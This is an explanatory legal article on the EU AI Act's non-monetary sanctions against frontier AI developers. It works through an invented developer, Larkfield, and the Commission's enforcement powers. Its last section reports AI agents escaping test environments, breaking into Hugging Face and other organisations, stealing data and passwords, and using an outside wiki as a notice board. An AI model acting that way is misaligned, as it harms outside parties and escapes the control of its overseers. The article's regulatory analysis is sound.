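# Orders, suspensions and market withdrawal as sanctions for frontier AI developers

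## What are non-monetary sanctions for AI developers?

Non-monetary sanctions are legal measures that require a company to do something or stop doing something, rather than pay a fine. For AI developers, they range from an order to correct a fault to an order to take a model off the market and disable the copies that customers already hold. Their use against the largest AI developers is a recent prospect. On 11 September 2026, after incidents involving OpenAI's software agents, a spokesman for the European Commission told journalists that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) that a public mention of recall in connection with actual incidents was new.

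### The companies and their duties

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, uses "general-purpose AI model" to mean a model that can perform many different tasks and that other companies can build into many products. The model is the trained core, and a chatbot or coding assistant built on it is an "AI system".

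The heaviest European duties fall on providers of models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk to the EU market or public from the most capable models. *Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these providers to test their models, including by deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office (the part of the European Commission that supervises them), and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on against intruders. They must also give evaluators access to their models. The Commission may examine a model itself, and it has adopted detailed rules on how it selects independent experts for the work.

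California imposes comparable duties through SB 53, a September 2025 law. It applies most fully to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*. These companies must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, as Goodwin explained in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

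Most of these duties require a developer to gather information and share it. A developer can therefore break the law without hurting anyone, or comply fully and still release a dangerous model. A regulator with only one kind of sanction will handle one of these situations badly.

### The measures in order of severity

| Measure | What the developer must do | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Remediation order | Correct a breach or reduce a risk, while the model may stay available | When the developer has fixed the fault |
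| Restriction | Limit where, to whom or with which functions it offers the model | When the regulator lifts the limit |
| Suspension | Stop offering the model, or stop its use, for a time | On a set date, or once the developer meets a condition |
| Withdrawal | Stop further supply of the model on a market | No built-in end |
| Recall | Also reach copies and access that customers already have, by return or by disabling use | No built-in end |

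Four of the five sanctions appear in the European Commission's text of *Article 93*, the AI Act's provision on measures against model providers. The article does not name suspension, but a restriction with an end date would presumably have much the same effect. Similar sanctions exist outside AI. British environmental regulators can issue compliance, restoration and stop notices alongside monetary penalties, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley.

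The two most severe terms, withdrawal and recall, fit AI models less neatly than they appear to in the table. The European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines withdrawal as preventing an AI *system* in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall as getting a system back from the organisations that use it, taking it out of service or disabling it. Neither definition mentions models, so lawyers have to apply both to models by analogy. This is easy enough for a copy on a customer's own server but harder for a model that customers use over the internet, because it is debatable whether a subscriber has already received the product or receives it anew with every answer.

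### One skipped assessment, five orders

Larkfield, an invented company, has worldwide turnover of €4 billion a year. Its best model, L4, brings in €600 million of that from customers in the EU, or €50 million a month. Most of these customers use L4 through Larkfield's servers, but two banks run copies in their own data centres. In the spring, Larkfield gives L4 the ability to work unattended for hours, browsing the web and running code. The company is required to assess how this affects the risk of large-scale cyberattacks but, with the launch date close, skips the assessment.

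Under a remediation order, the regulator gives Larkfield eight weeks to do the work and hand over the results. Thirty engineers stop working on the next model to build tests in which they try to get L4 to break into practice networks. Customers notice no change unless the tests reveal a problem and Larkfield adds filters. Larkfield pays for salaries and outside testers, and the next model launches later.

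The regulator may prefer to restrict L4 until the results are in. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists many ways a developer can restrict a model on its own servers, including blocking or admitting particular users, capping the number of prompts per hour, filtering outputs, cutting the model off from other software and banning high-stakes uses. Under a restriction, Larkfield switches off L4's unattended mode for European accounts and changes nothing else. A law firm can still have L4 summarise contracts, but a software company can no longer leave it writing code overnight. If the unattended mode earned a third of L4's European revenue, Larkfield loses about €17 million a month.

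A suspension temporarily cuts off all European customers from L4. The engineers keep L4 running elsewhere and send European requests to its predecessor, L3. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to prepare such fallbacks in advance, above all for customers in safety-critical work. Some products will break anyway, because their makers tuned them to L4. Larkfield loses €50 million a month, less whatever L3 earns, and some customers switch to a competitor permanently. The damage grows with the model's time on the market, and L4 has been on sale for a year. By contrast, Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days. Both companies acted voluntarily, before many customers had built anything on the models.

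A withdrawal has no end date. On a narrow reading, it closes L4 to new European customers but lets existing subscribers keep their access, so revenue declines as contracts lapse. This would cost Larkfield less than the suspension in the first month but much more over three years, which is a reason to treat the order of severity as rough. On a broader reading, every answer from Larkfield's servers is a new supply, so a withdrawal cuts everyone off at once. The AI Act gives some support to the broader reading, because "making available on the market" includes supply for use as well as for distribution.

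In a recall, Larkfield's engineers cancel every European access key, and its account managers ask the two banks to delete their copies and prove it. The banks rebuild their fraud checks on another developer's model. Larkfield loses all its European revenue from L4 and faces claims for refunds. The recall depends on Larkfield knowing who has the model. If it had released L4 as an open-weight model, with trained parameters that anyone can download and run, it would have no keys to cancel and no list of copies. O'Brien and colleagues regard restrictions on such models as largely unenforceable.

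### Injunctions, commitments and deletion orders

Four other instruments fall outside that ranking. An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something, which the court enforces through penalties for contempt. The term covers both mild and severe orders, since a judge could order Larkfield to file its assessment or to stop selling L4 altogether. An interim measure is an urgent temporary order that a regulator or court makes before anyone has finally established a breach. It can also be mild or severe.

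A binding commitment is a promise that the company drafts and the regulator turns into a legal duty instead of taking further action. In the EU, this can happen during a "structured dialogue" under the AI Act. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission may make the offer binding and declare the matter closed. Larkfield, for example, might promise to keep the unattended mode off until outside testers approve it. The effect on its customers would be the same as under a restriction, but Larkfield would have chosen the wording and probably the timetable.

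A model deletion order requires a company to destroy a model or algorithm that it built from unlawfully obtained data. It affects the developer more severely than a recall. After a recall, Larkfield still has L4 and can repair it, sell it on other continents and deploy it internally. After deletion, it has to train a new model. O'Brien and colleagues describe a similar form of shutdown, which they call decommissioning, in which the developer destroys the model and the associated data and systems. A deletion order would suit Larkfield's case poorly, though, because the fault is a missing assessment, which destroying the model would not fix.

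### Punishing, compelling and preventing

These measures can serve different purposes, although people often call them all "penalties". If the regulator suspends L4 for ninety days because Larkfield broke the law, and nothing Larkfield does can shorten the suspension, the regulator is punishing a past breach. If L4 may instead return on the day the assessment arrives, the regulator is forcing compliance, and Larkfield can end the suspension at any time by doing the required work. A suspension can also aim to prevent imminent harm. Suppose security researchers show L4 helping criminals break into hospital networks, and the regulator suspends it the same afternoon, before anyone has looked into whether Larkfield neglected a duty. That suspension should last as long as the danger does, even if Larkfield's paperwork turns out to be perfect.

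A suspension order has the same immediate effect on Larkfield's service whether it is meant to compel compliance, prevent harm or punish. The differences are the reason for the order and the condition for lifting it. For example, if Larkfield submits a sound assessment six months after the deadline, an order meant to compel the assessment no longer has a purpose. An order meant to prevent harm may still be justified, depending on what the assessment found. The case for punishing Larkfield for missing the deadline is unchanged.

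American judges have struggled with the distinction for over a century, mostly in cases about contempt of court. In *Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (1994), the US Supreme Court set out the classic contrast between jailing someone until he obeys, which he can end by obeying, and jailing him for a fixed term because he disobeyed. The justices would not let a court's stated purpose settle the question, and they doubted that an order's wording could settle it. "Do not strike" looks like a prohibition and "Continue working" like a command, yet a union obeys both by the same conduct. "Do not offer L4 unassessed" and "assess L4 if you wish to offer it" are a similar pair.

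In American law, injunctions are meant to prevent future violations. In *Hecht Co. v. Bowles* (1944), inspectors had found some 3,700 sales above the wartime price limits at a Washington department store, with overcharges of about $4,600. The trial judge refused an injunction because the store had acted in good faith and corrected its mistakes at once. The US Supreme Court agreed that judges had discretion to refuse, since the injunction was historically "designed to deter, not to punish", but it left open whether this judge had used his discretion properly. It also said that a company does not escape an injunction merely by stopping. In *United States v. Oregon State Medical Society* (1952), however, the Court held that conduct which had ended seven years earlier did not justify an injunction without some threat that it would resume. A fine for the same conduct would not require such a threat.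 A developer that corrects its conduct before the hearing therefore weakens the case for an injunction much more than the case for a fine.

### Money at the end of the chain

Orders are usually backed by the threat of a fine in case the company ignores them. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 101*, the Commission may fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently failing to comply with a measure requested under Article 93. The same maximum applies to refusing access to evaluators and to the original breach, so the Commission may fine a provider without first issuing an order. For example, it could fine Larkfield for the skipped assessment, order it to do the assessment, and fine it again if it refused.

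The largest single fine Larkfield could face for disobeying an order is 3% of turnover, or €120 million. If it obeys an order to suspend L4, it loses €50 million in revenue a month, so by the middle of the third month it has lost more than the maximum fine. This comparison overstates the incentive to disobey, because revenue is not profit and a company that openly defies a regulator risks more than one fine. But it shows that the force of an order depends partly on the size of the fine for disobeying it.

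In American courts the corresponding step is contempt, and *Bagwell* shows when contempt fines require a jury trial. A Virginia judge had barred a striking miners' union from a long list of acts, including blocking entrances and scattering tyre-damaging spikes on roads. After finding 72 violations, he said he would fine the union $100,000 for each future violent breach and $20,000 for each non-violent one. The fines came to more than $64 million. The judge called them coercive, but the Supreme Court held that the $52 million still in dispute was criminal punishment, which required a jury trial. The union had no way to purge a fine once it was imposed, and the judge had in effect been policing a whole code of conduct. In civil proceedings, a judge can still impose daily fines for failing to perform a definite act, because those fines stop when the company obeys.

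By that reasoning, an American court could quickly pressure Larkfield to file one named assessment by fining it for each day of delay. An injunction to "manage the risks of L4 responsibly" would take much longer to enforce. Paying a contempt fine also would not settle the original breach. In *In re Debs*, an 1895 railway strike case republished by Justia, the Supreme Court held that the penalty for violating an injunction is no substitute for prosecuting offences committed during the violation.

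## What can the EU AI Office order a model provider to do?

The AI Office can order a provider to hand over documents, open its model to testers, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It is less clear whether the office can order a provider to carry out a risk assessment it has skipped, because the article on orders does not mention the article that contains this duty. The office cannot switch off a model itself. If a provider refuses an order, the next step under the AI Act is a fine.

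National regulators cannot issue these orders. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office, according to SpringLex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) also describes the AI Office as having sole authority over these rules. Some articles name the Commission and others the AI Office, but this makes little legal difference because the Act treats a reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including companies based outside the EU.

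The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began to apply. Under Article 111, providers of models that reached the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer that skipped its cyberattack assessment, launched L3 in June 2025 and L4 that autumn. L4 must comply now, while L3 has until August 2027. If the Commission suspends L4 and Larkfield moves its European customers back to L3, they will be using a model that does not have to comply yet.

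It is unclear whether the Commission can act against L3 before August 2027. Article 111 postpones the provider's duties, but the Commission can investigate a systemic risk without alleging a breach of duty, so it may not have to wait. However, the European Commission (2025) wrote in its list of frequently asked questions that the Act "will apply" to these older models from 2 August 2027, which would mean that its powers over them also start then.

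### Talks and information requests

The AI Office prefers to begin with informal talks, which it calls technical compliance dialogues. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes them as "a first tool of choice". The Office's staff have held them since 2025, asking providers how they assess and reduce systemic risks and suggesting improvements. Articles 91 to 93, which contain the formal powers, do not mention the talks, so a company that declines an invitation breaks none of those articles. But it can expect a formal request soon afterwards, because the Commission plans to use its formal powers where talks "are not sufficient".

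A case can also start with a complaint from a company that builds its product on someone else's model. According to the European Commission's complaints page, such a company may report that the model's provider has breached Articles 53 to 55. A software company that relies on L4 could therefore report Larkfield's missing assessment if it found out about it.

The first formal step is an information request. *Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask for the documentation that providers must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance, even if it does not suspect a breach. It may also send a request on behalf of the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, if the panel needs the information for its work and the request is proportionate.

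Each request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, list the information required, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The Act sets no minimum period for answering. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the detailed rules of procedure, requires the European Commission to consider the circumstances when it sets a deadline. It also allows a provider to ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline passes.

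If the AI Office asks Larkfield for its cyberattack assessment, a truthful answer will expose the breach, because Larkfield doesn't have one. If Larkfield hurriedly writes an assessment and backdates it, the Commission will have a second reason to fine the company. Larkfield's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but Larkfield remains responsible for what they send.

Companies that have not signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models can expect more of these requests and will have to answer in more detail. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, points to guidelines in which the Commission promises greater trust to companies that have signed. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed by the time he wrote, and Meta was the best-known company that had not.

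### Testing the model

The AI Office can also test a model, but under the European Commission's text of *Article 92* it must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, on which the member states sit. It also needs one of two grounds. The first is that the information it requested is not enough to judge whether the provider complies. The second, which applies only to models with systemic risk, is that it wants to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after a formal alert from the scientific panel. The AI Office can use the second ground without first requesting documents.

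Under the implementing regulation, the testers can get access to the model's source code, its weights (its trained parameters) and the computers that host it, and can inspect and change its internal state while it runs. The Commission may ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. If Larkfield's engineers can run L4 without its safety filters, the Commission's testers can ask to do the same. The Commission may also make Larkfield switch off any logging that would record what the testers do, so that Larkfield can't learn the test questions and train L4 to pass them.

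Several safeguards protect the provider. The Commission must state the legal basis, purpose and reasons for its request, specify the technical means and the deadline, and ask only for access that suits the evaluation's aims. When it appoints outside experts, it must check for shared ownership or staff and for contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. The experts must keep secrets confidential, and Larkfield can object in writing if it doubts their independence or competence. However, neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation sets a deadline for finishing an evaluation, and some orders must wait for the result.

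### The gap in Article 93

After that, the Commission may request measures under Article 93. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first, but it does not have to. The article covers three groups of measures, all of which must be "necessary and appropriate".

| Point in Article 93(1) | What the Commission may request | Further condition in the text |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54 | None |
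| (b) | Measures to mitigate a risk | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level |
| (c) | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | None |

Articles 53 and 54 contain the milder duties. Under Article 53, providers must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Under Article 54, providers from outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. Point (a) does not cover Article 55, which contains the duties to assess systemic risks, report serious incidents and guard the model against intruders.

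Because Larkfield breached Article 55, the Commission cannot, on the plain wording, use point (a) to give it eight weeks to do the assessment. Point (b) is also a poor fit, because the Commission would have to evaluate L4 first and could then request only mitigation, which Article 55 treats as a separate task from assessing risk. The same problem would arise with a company that reports serious incidents three weeks late, because prompt reporting is not obviously a way of mitigating the model's risks.

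The drafters may have left Article 55 out on purpose, so that a company would face orders about systemic risk only after the Commission had tested its model. The omission may also be an oversight. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, Recital 164 in the Act's explanatory preamble envisages that the AI Office can take the necessary actions to monitor whether model providers comply with their duties. The recital makes no exception for Article 55, but a recital only helps to interpret a law and cannot create a power that the articles do not contain.

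The Commission could get around the gap by fining Larkfield straight away for skipping the assessment, since the power to fine covers breaches of all the Act's "relevant provisions". It could also use point (c) to restrict L4 until Larkfield hands in the assessment, which would put much the same pressure on Larkfield as an order to write it.

Oddly, the Commission therefore needs a completed evaluation and a substantiated concern before it can request an extra filter on L4 to reduce a systemic risk, but on the face of the text, it only needs to find it necessary and appropriate to request that Larkfield take L4 off the market.

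Christoph describes Articles 91 to 93 as powers that escalate in sequence, with withdrawal as the extreme option once the AI Office has found non-compliance or a serious systemic risk. There is a good argument for a reading like this, because a measure has to be necessary *for* something, and the only aims that Article 93 mentions are compliance and the reduction of systemic risk. EU law also requires measures to be proportionate, so a court would ask whether a milder order would have worked. But the drafters wrote a condition into point (b) and left it out of point (c), where they could easily have repeated it. A court would probably make the Commission prove a breach or a real danger before a withdrawal, but it would have little reason to insist on a full evaluation.

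Point (c) is also difficult to apply because the Act defines "withdrawal" and "recall" only for AI systems. The Commission can probably still use the power, because Article 93 expressly names the model as the thing to withdraw or recall, and a court would try to give those words some effect. But the missing definitions make the wording of each order important. If the Commission simply told Larkfield to "withdraw L4", Larkfield might stop signing up new customers but leave existing subscribers connected. The Commission can fine only intentional or negligent disobedience, and Larkfield could argue that it had honestly chosen between two reasonable readings. An order to cancel all EU access keys by a given date would leave less room for that defence.

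### Whether a "request" is binding

A "request" from the Commission is binding for practical purposes, because the Commission can fine a provider for ignoring it. The implementing regulation supports this reading by analogy. The Commission requests access to a model by formal decision, and the provider must then give access within the time set.

A provider could argue that requests under Article 93 are optional, because Articles 91 and 92 both state that the provider "shall supply" the information requested and Article 93 has no matching sentence. But Article 93 also doesn't say that compliance is optional, though EU legislators have said so explicitly elsewhere. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, lets the AI Office seek information about certain AI systems by "simple request", but the Office must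 tell the company that there is no obligation to answer.

The provider's main protection at this stage comes from product safety law. Article 94 of the AI Act gives model providers the rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, *Procedural rights of economic operators*. Article 18 requires a regulator to state the exact grounds for an order, send the order without delay and explain how the company can challenge it. The regulator must also hear the company first, allowing at least 10 working days, unless the matter is too urgent. A provider might therefore have two weeks to argue against an order to take its best model off the European market.

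### Commitments instead of orders

Larkfield may prefer to negotiate binding commitments during the structured dialogue, but only providers of models with systemic risk can do this, and only for commitments that address such a risk. A company whose copyright policy is in dispute would have to settle informally or wait for an order.

Christoph compares the procedure to EU competition law, in which companies often promise to change their conduct in return for the end of an investigation. Breaking a binding commitment is itself an offence under competition law, and the Commission can fine the company for it, but the AI Act's list of finable conduct by model providers does not include it. The nearest item is failure to comply with a measure "requested" under Article 93, whereas a commitment is *offered* by the provider. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission may still reopen fine proceedings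 that it has closed if the provider breaks its commitments, if the decision to close them rested on false information, or if the systemic risk changes significantly. It could then fine Larkfield for the original breach, but Larkfield would have gained time, and the Commission would have to prove a case that it had hoped to avoid.

### Fines

The last resort is a fine under Article 101. The European Commission's consolidated text of the article sets the same limit for all breaches, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, including for ignoring an information request or refusing access to a model. Secondary accounts disagree about the limit. Christoph gives a lower one for those two breaches, 1% or €7.5 million. These figures match the ones in Article 99 for misleading information about AI systems, which may explain the confusion. Under the Commission's text, Larkfield could be fined up to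 €120 million for refusing to let testers in, rather than €40 million.

A fine requires a much more elaborate procedure than an order. The Commission opens proceedings and sends the provider its preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It may also see the evidence. Larkfield would receive every document mentioned in the findings, with other companies' secrets redacted. A small group of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts could see nearly all the other documents unredacted, if they did not show them to Larkfield.

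These rights apply to an order under Article 93 only if the Commission is also preparing a fine. Under the implementing regulation, the provider can see the file only after it has received preliminary findings, which the Commission does not have to issue before it requests a withdrawal. Larkfield could rely on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which gives everyone a right to see their own file, but the regulation's detailed rules on access would not apply. A company can therefore lose access to the European market for a model with fewer procedural protections than it would have against a modest fine.

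When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach and any commitments made, including those under codes of practice. It has five years from the breach, or from the end of a continuing breach, to impose the fine. Most investigative steps, even an invitation to a structured dialogue, restart this period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time spent in court.

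The Commission probably cannot impose periodic penalty payments, which build up for as long as a company disobeys. Article 101 gives it the power to impose fines, and mentions periodic payments only in a sentence about how to set the amount of "the fine or periodic penalty payment". The implementing regulation's time limits also refer to periodic payments, but no provision on models authorises them. These references probably result from careless drafting, and a court would be unlikely to infer a power to punish from them. If Larkfield ignored an order for months, the Commission would have to bring new proceedings for each further fine, with new findings and another 21 days for Larkfield to reply.

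### Urgent interim measures

These steps could take months, and a model might do serious damage in the meantime. The Commission therefore included an emergency power in its draft rules of procedure, which were open for comment from 12 March to 9 April 2026 (CMS, *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings*, 2026). The final regulation, which entered into force on 10 August 2026, kept the power (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, 2026).

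Under Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation, the Commission may order interim measures before it opens proceedings for a fine, but only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. It needs a "prima facie finding" of a breach, meaning evidence that appears at first sight to show one, but does not have to prove the breach. The measures may include keeping a model off the market. Judging by Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, the draft used almost the same words, so the consultation seems to have left the power intact. Providers did win more time to answer preliminary findings, 21 days instead of 14.

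The legal basis for interim measures is weak. The implementing regulation cites the AI Act as its basis, in particular Articles 92(6) and 101(6). Article 92(6) requires the Commission to set out arrangements for evaluating models and choosing experts, and Article 101(6) requires arrangements and safeguards for proceedings that may end in a fine. Neither article mentions interim measures, and no recital in the implementing regulation explains them. Under the EU treaties, the Commission may use an implementing act to fill in the details of a law, but not to add to it. For cartels and large online platforms, EU legislators put the Commission's interim powers in the main competition regulation and the Digital Services Act themselves.

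The Commission's best answer is probably that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model whenever this is necessary and appropriate, and that Article 5(3) only describes an urgent use of that power and adds a stricter test. This defence would work best if the Commission based its order on both provisions. Relying on both would also help the Commission fine Larkfield for ignoring the order, because Article 101 penalises failure to comply with measures requested under Article 93 but does not mention interim measures. If the Commission relied on Article 5(3) alone, Larkfield could argue that no separate fine applied.

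The emergency power also does not cover every emergency. Suppose criminals use L4 to attack hospitals even though Larkfield has done every assessment and taken every precaution the Act requires. The Commission could not find even an apparent infringement, so it could not use Article 5(3). It would have to restrict L4 under Article 93(1)(c) and shorten or skip the hearing on grounds of urgency. That could be just as fast, so the emergency power may add little. Its main practical value may be to make clear in advance that the Commission is prepared to block a launch. The emergency power sets no maximum length for an interim measure and no deadline for opening the proceedings that should follow.

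### Separate powers over AI systems

Larkfield also sells its own chat assistant, which runs on L4. The assistant is an AI system, so the AI Office has different powers over it than over L4. The Office's powers over systems come from the Digital Omnibus and have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 75*, the AI Office alone supervises AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. It also supervises systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. Exceptions include systems in products such as medical devices, in critical infrastructure and in the administration of justice, and certain systems that banks or police forces provide. The AI Office therefore supervises Larkfield's assistant. If a bank builds its own fraud checker on L4, a national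 regulator supervises the checker, while the AI Office remains responsible for L4 itself.

The AI Office has the powers of a national market surveillance authority over the systems it supervises. It can withdraw or recall a system after notifying the authority in each country concerned. The rules for systems are generally tougher and more complete than those for models.

| | Models | The same provider's AI systems |
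|---|---|---|
| Order to comply | Articles 53 and 54 | Any relevant provision of the Act |
| Inspection of business premises | No express power | Yes, with police help if the company obstructs it |
| Fine for breaking a binding commitment | Not on the list | Yes |
| Periodic penalty payments | Mentioned, but no clear power | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |
| Preliminary findings | Before a fine | Before any decision that the company has broken the rules |

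*Article 75c* limits periodic payments to 5% of "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover" per day. The wording is awkward, but the natural reading is 5% of an average day's turnover. For Larkfield, which has an annual turnover of €4 billion, that is about €550,000 for each day it disobeys.

The AI Office cannot simply use these stronger powers to fill the gap in Article 93. They enforce the duties on AI systems, but Larkfield's duty to assess systemic risk applies to the model. The AI Office also separates complaints about the two, and its form for AI systems excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, as PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* explains. An order against the assistant would also leave L4 available to every company that connects directly to the model.

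For now, the AI Office has few duties on AI systems to enforce. Under the European Commission's timeline, enforcement of the Act's prohibitions and transparency rules starts in August 2026, and new bans on systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material apply from 2 December 2026. The detailed requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, start only in December 2027 or August 2028. The AI Office could therefore order Larkfield to withdraw an assistant that breaches the new deepfake ban well before it could act against a badly tested recruitment tool.

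### Challenging an order in court

Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a provider normally has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul an order. The court can annul an unlawful order but cannot rewrite it. The EU courts have wider powers over fines, because Article 101 of the AI Act gives them "unlimited jurisdiction" to cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

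Much of Larkfield's case would rest on gaps in the legislation. If the Commission ordered it to comply with Article 55, Larkfield could argue that Article 93 does not give the Commission that power. If the Commission issued an interim measure, Larkfield could challenge the decision and ask the court to disregard Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation as unlawful. Larkfield would probably contest a withdrawal by arguing that switching off L4's unattended mode would have been enough.

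Suing does not suspend the order. Larkfield would have to apply separately to the president of the General Court for a suspension under Articles 278 and 279 of the treaty. It would need to show that its case has some merit at first sight and that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment. The president would also weigh Larkfield's interests against the public's. In a very urgent case, the president can suspend an order provisionally before the Commission has replied.

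Irreparable harm would be the hardest part to prove. EU judges generally treat lost money as reparable because a company can claim damages later. They make an exception if the loss threatens the company's survival or would permanently damage its market position. L4's European sales make up 15% of Larkfield's turnover, so a suspension would hurt the company but not bankrupt it. Larkfield would do better to show that customers who rebuild their products on a competitor's model will not come back. The Commission would reply that an unassessed model capable of helping with cyberattacks endangers everyone else while the case is pending. A judge with no technical training would have to decide between these arguments within weeks.

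## How has the Commission used these powers so far?

No EU judge has had to decide such a case yet, because by early December 2026 the Commission had not publicly requested any measure under Article 93. It had not announced a fine or a model evaluation either. In its first four months with these powers, it used only the mildest, the information request. It wrote to more than 30 companies in August and sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November, after AI agents the two companies were testing had reached outside organisations.

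### The incidents behind the questions

An AI agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. Developers test how dangerous their agents are by setting them hacking exercises in closed environments. In 2026, agents got out of several of these environments.

In July, agents running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 700 agents took part, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, and Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that they stole data and passwords. Anthropic's tests led to unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three companies'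 systems during a cybersecurity test, according to Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026).

A separate question is whether OpenAI properly reported two less famous incidents. On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a notice board. Two days later, the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report. Cornelißen points out that the Commission would not say when the report had arrived, although providers must report serious incidents without undue delay and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known for weeks.

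In the other incident, in May, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Researchers made it public on 11 September. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI never filed the report the AI Act required.

Because of the gap in Article 93, the Commission cannot easily order OpenAI to file the missing report. It can ask for the same facts in an information request, or it can fine the company. But the Commission could not fine anyone until August 2026, so OpenAI might argue that it cannot be fined for failing to file in May. The Commission would presumably answer that the report was still missing in August.

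### The August requests

Mondaq dates the first formal requests to 29 August, but the lawyer Mätzler gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's date is probably better, since his firm represents model providers and 29 August was a Saturday. The AI Office may have sent the letters on different days.

The requests went to two groups of companies. The AI Office asked one group, the developers of the most advanced models, about safety and security. The questions covered how they protect their models from intruders and from risks created by AI itself, how they use independent testers, and how they monitor a model once customers have it. The Commission did not publish these developers' names.

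The other group was more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined the AI Office's informal talks. They had to supply the summary and explain how they comply with EU copyright law.

The letters about training data attracted less attention, but they could easily lead to the first Article 93 measure. A missing summary is simple to prove because anyone can check whether a company has published one, and the Commission does not need to evaluate a model before ordering its provider to publish the summary. The Commission would have to prove far more before ordering OpenAI to reduce the risks that led to the Hugging Face attack.

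For some weeks it was unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received formal requests. The Commission said only that it was in close contact with both. By October, Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* (2026) named them among the recipients. According to a Euronews report that Constantin summarises, both had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. If this is right, the AI Office followed its stated practice of talking first.

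The August letters were titled "Simple request for information". This could mislead a recipient, because companies may ignore a "simple request" about an AI system, but these letters concerned models, and Mondaq treats them as legally binding. By November, every company that had received the safety questions had replied, according to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology.

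### From a public warning to further questions

On 11 September, the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, raised the possibility of recalling models in response to a journalist's question about OpenAI's agents. He said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He also mentioned evaluations and orders to reduce risk, which the Commission would normally try before a recall. He did not name a model or set a deadline, so his remarks were a reminder of the Commission's powers and had no legal effect.

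By then, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was already testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These tests do not appear to have been an Article 92 evaluation. ENISA is separate from the AI Office, and Boursorama reports that the agency could test Mythos only after months of negotiation, as the US government had largely kept the model inside the country.

On 9 October, the AI Office's scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission. It also discussed whether people can still monitor the newest models and whether AI systems are starting to improve themselves. The Commission has not reported that the panel issued a formal alert, which would have allowed the AI Office to move straight to testing a model.

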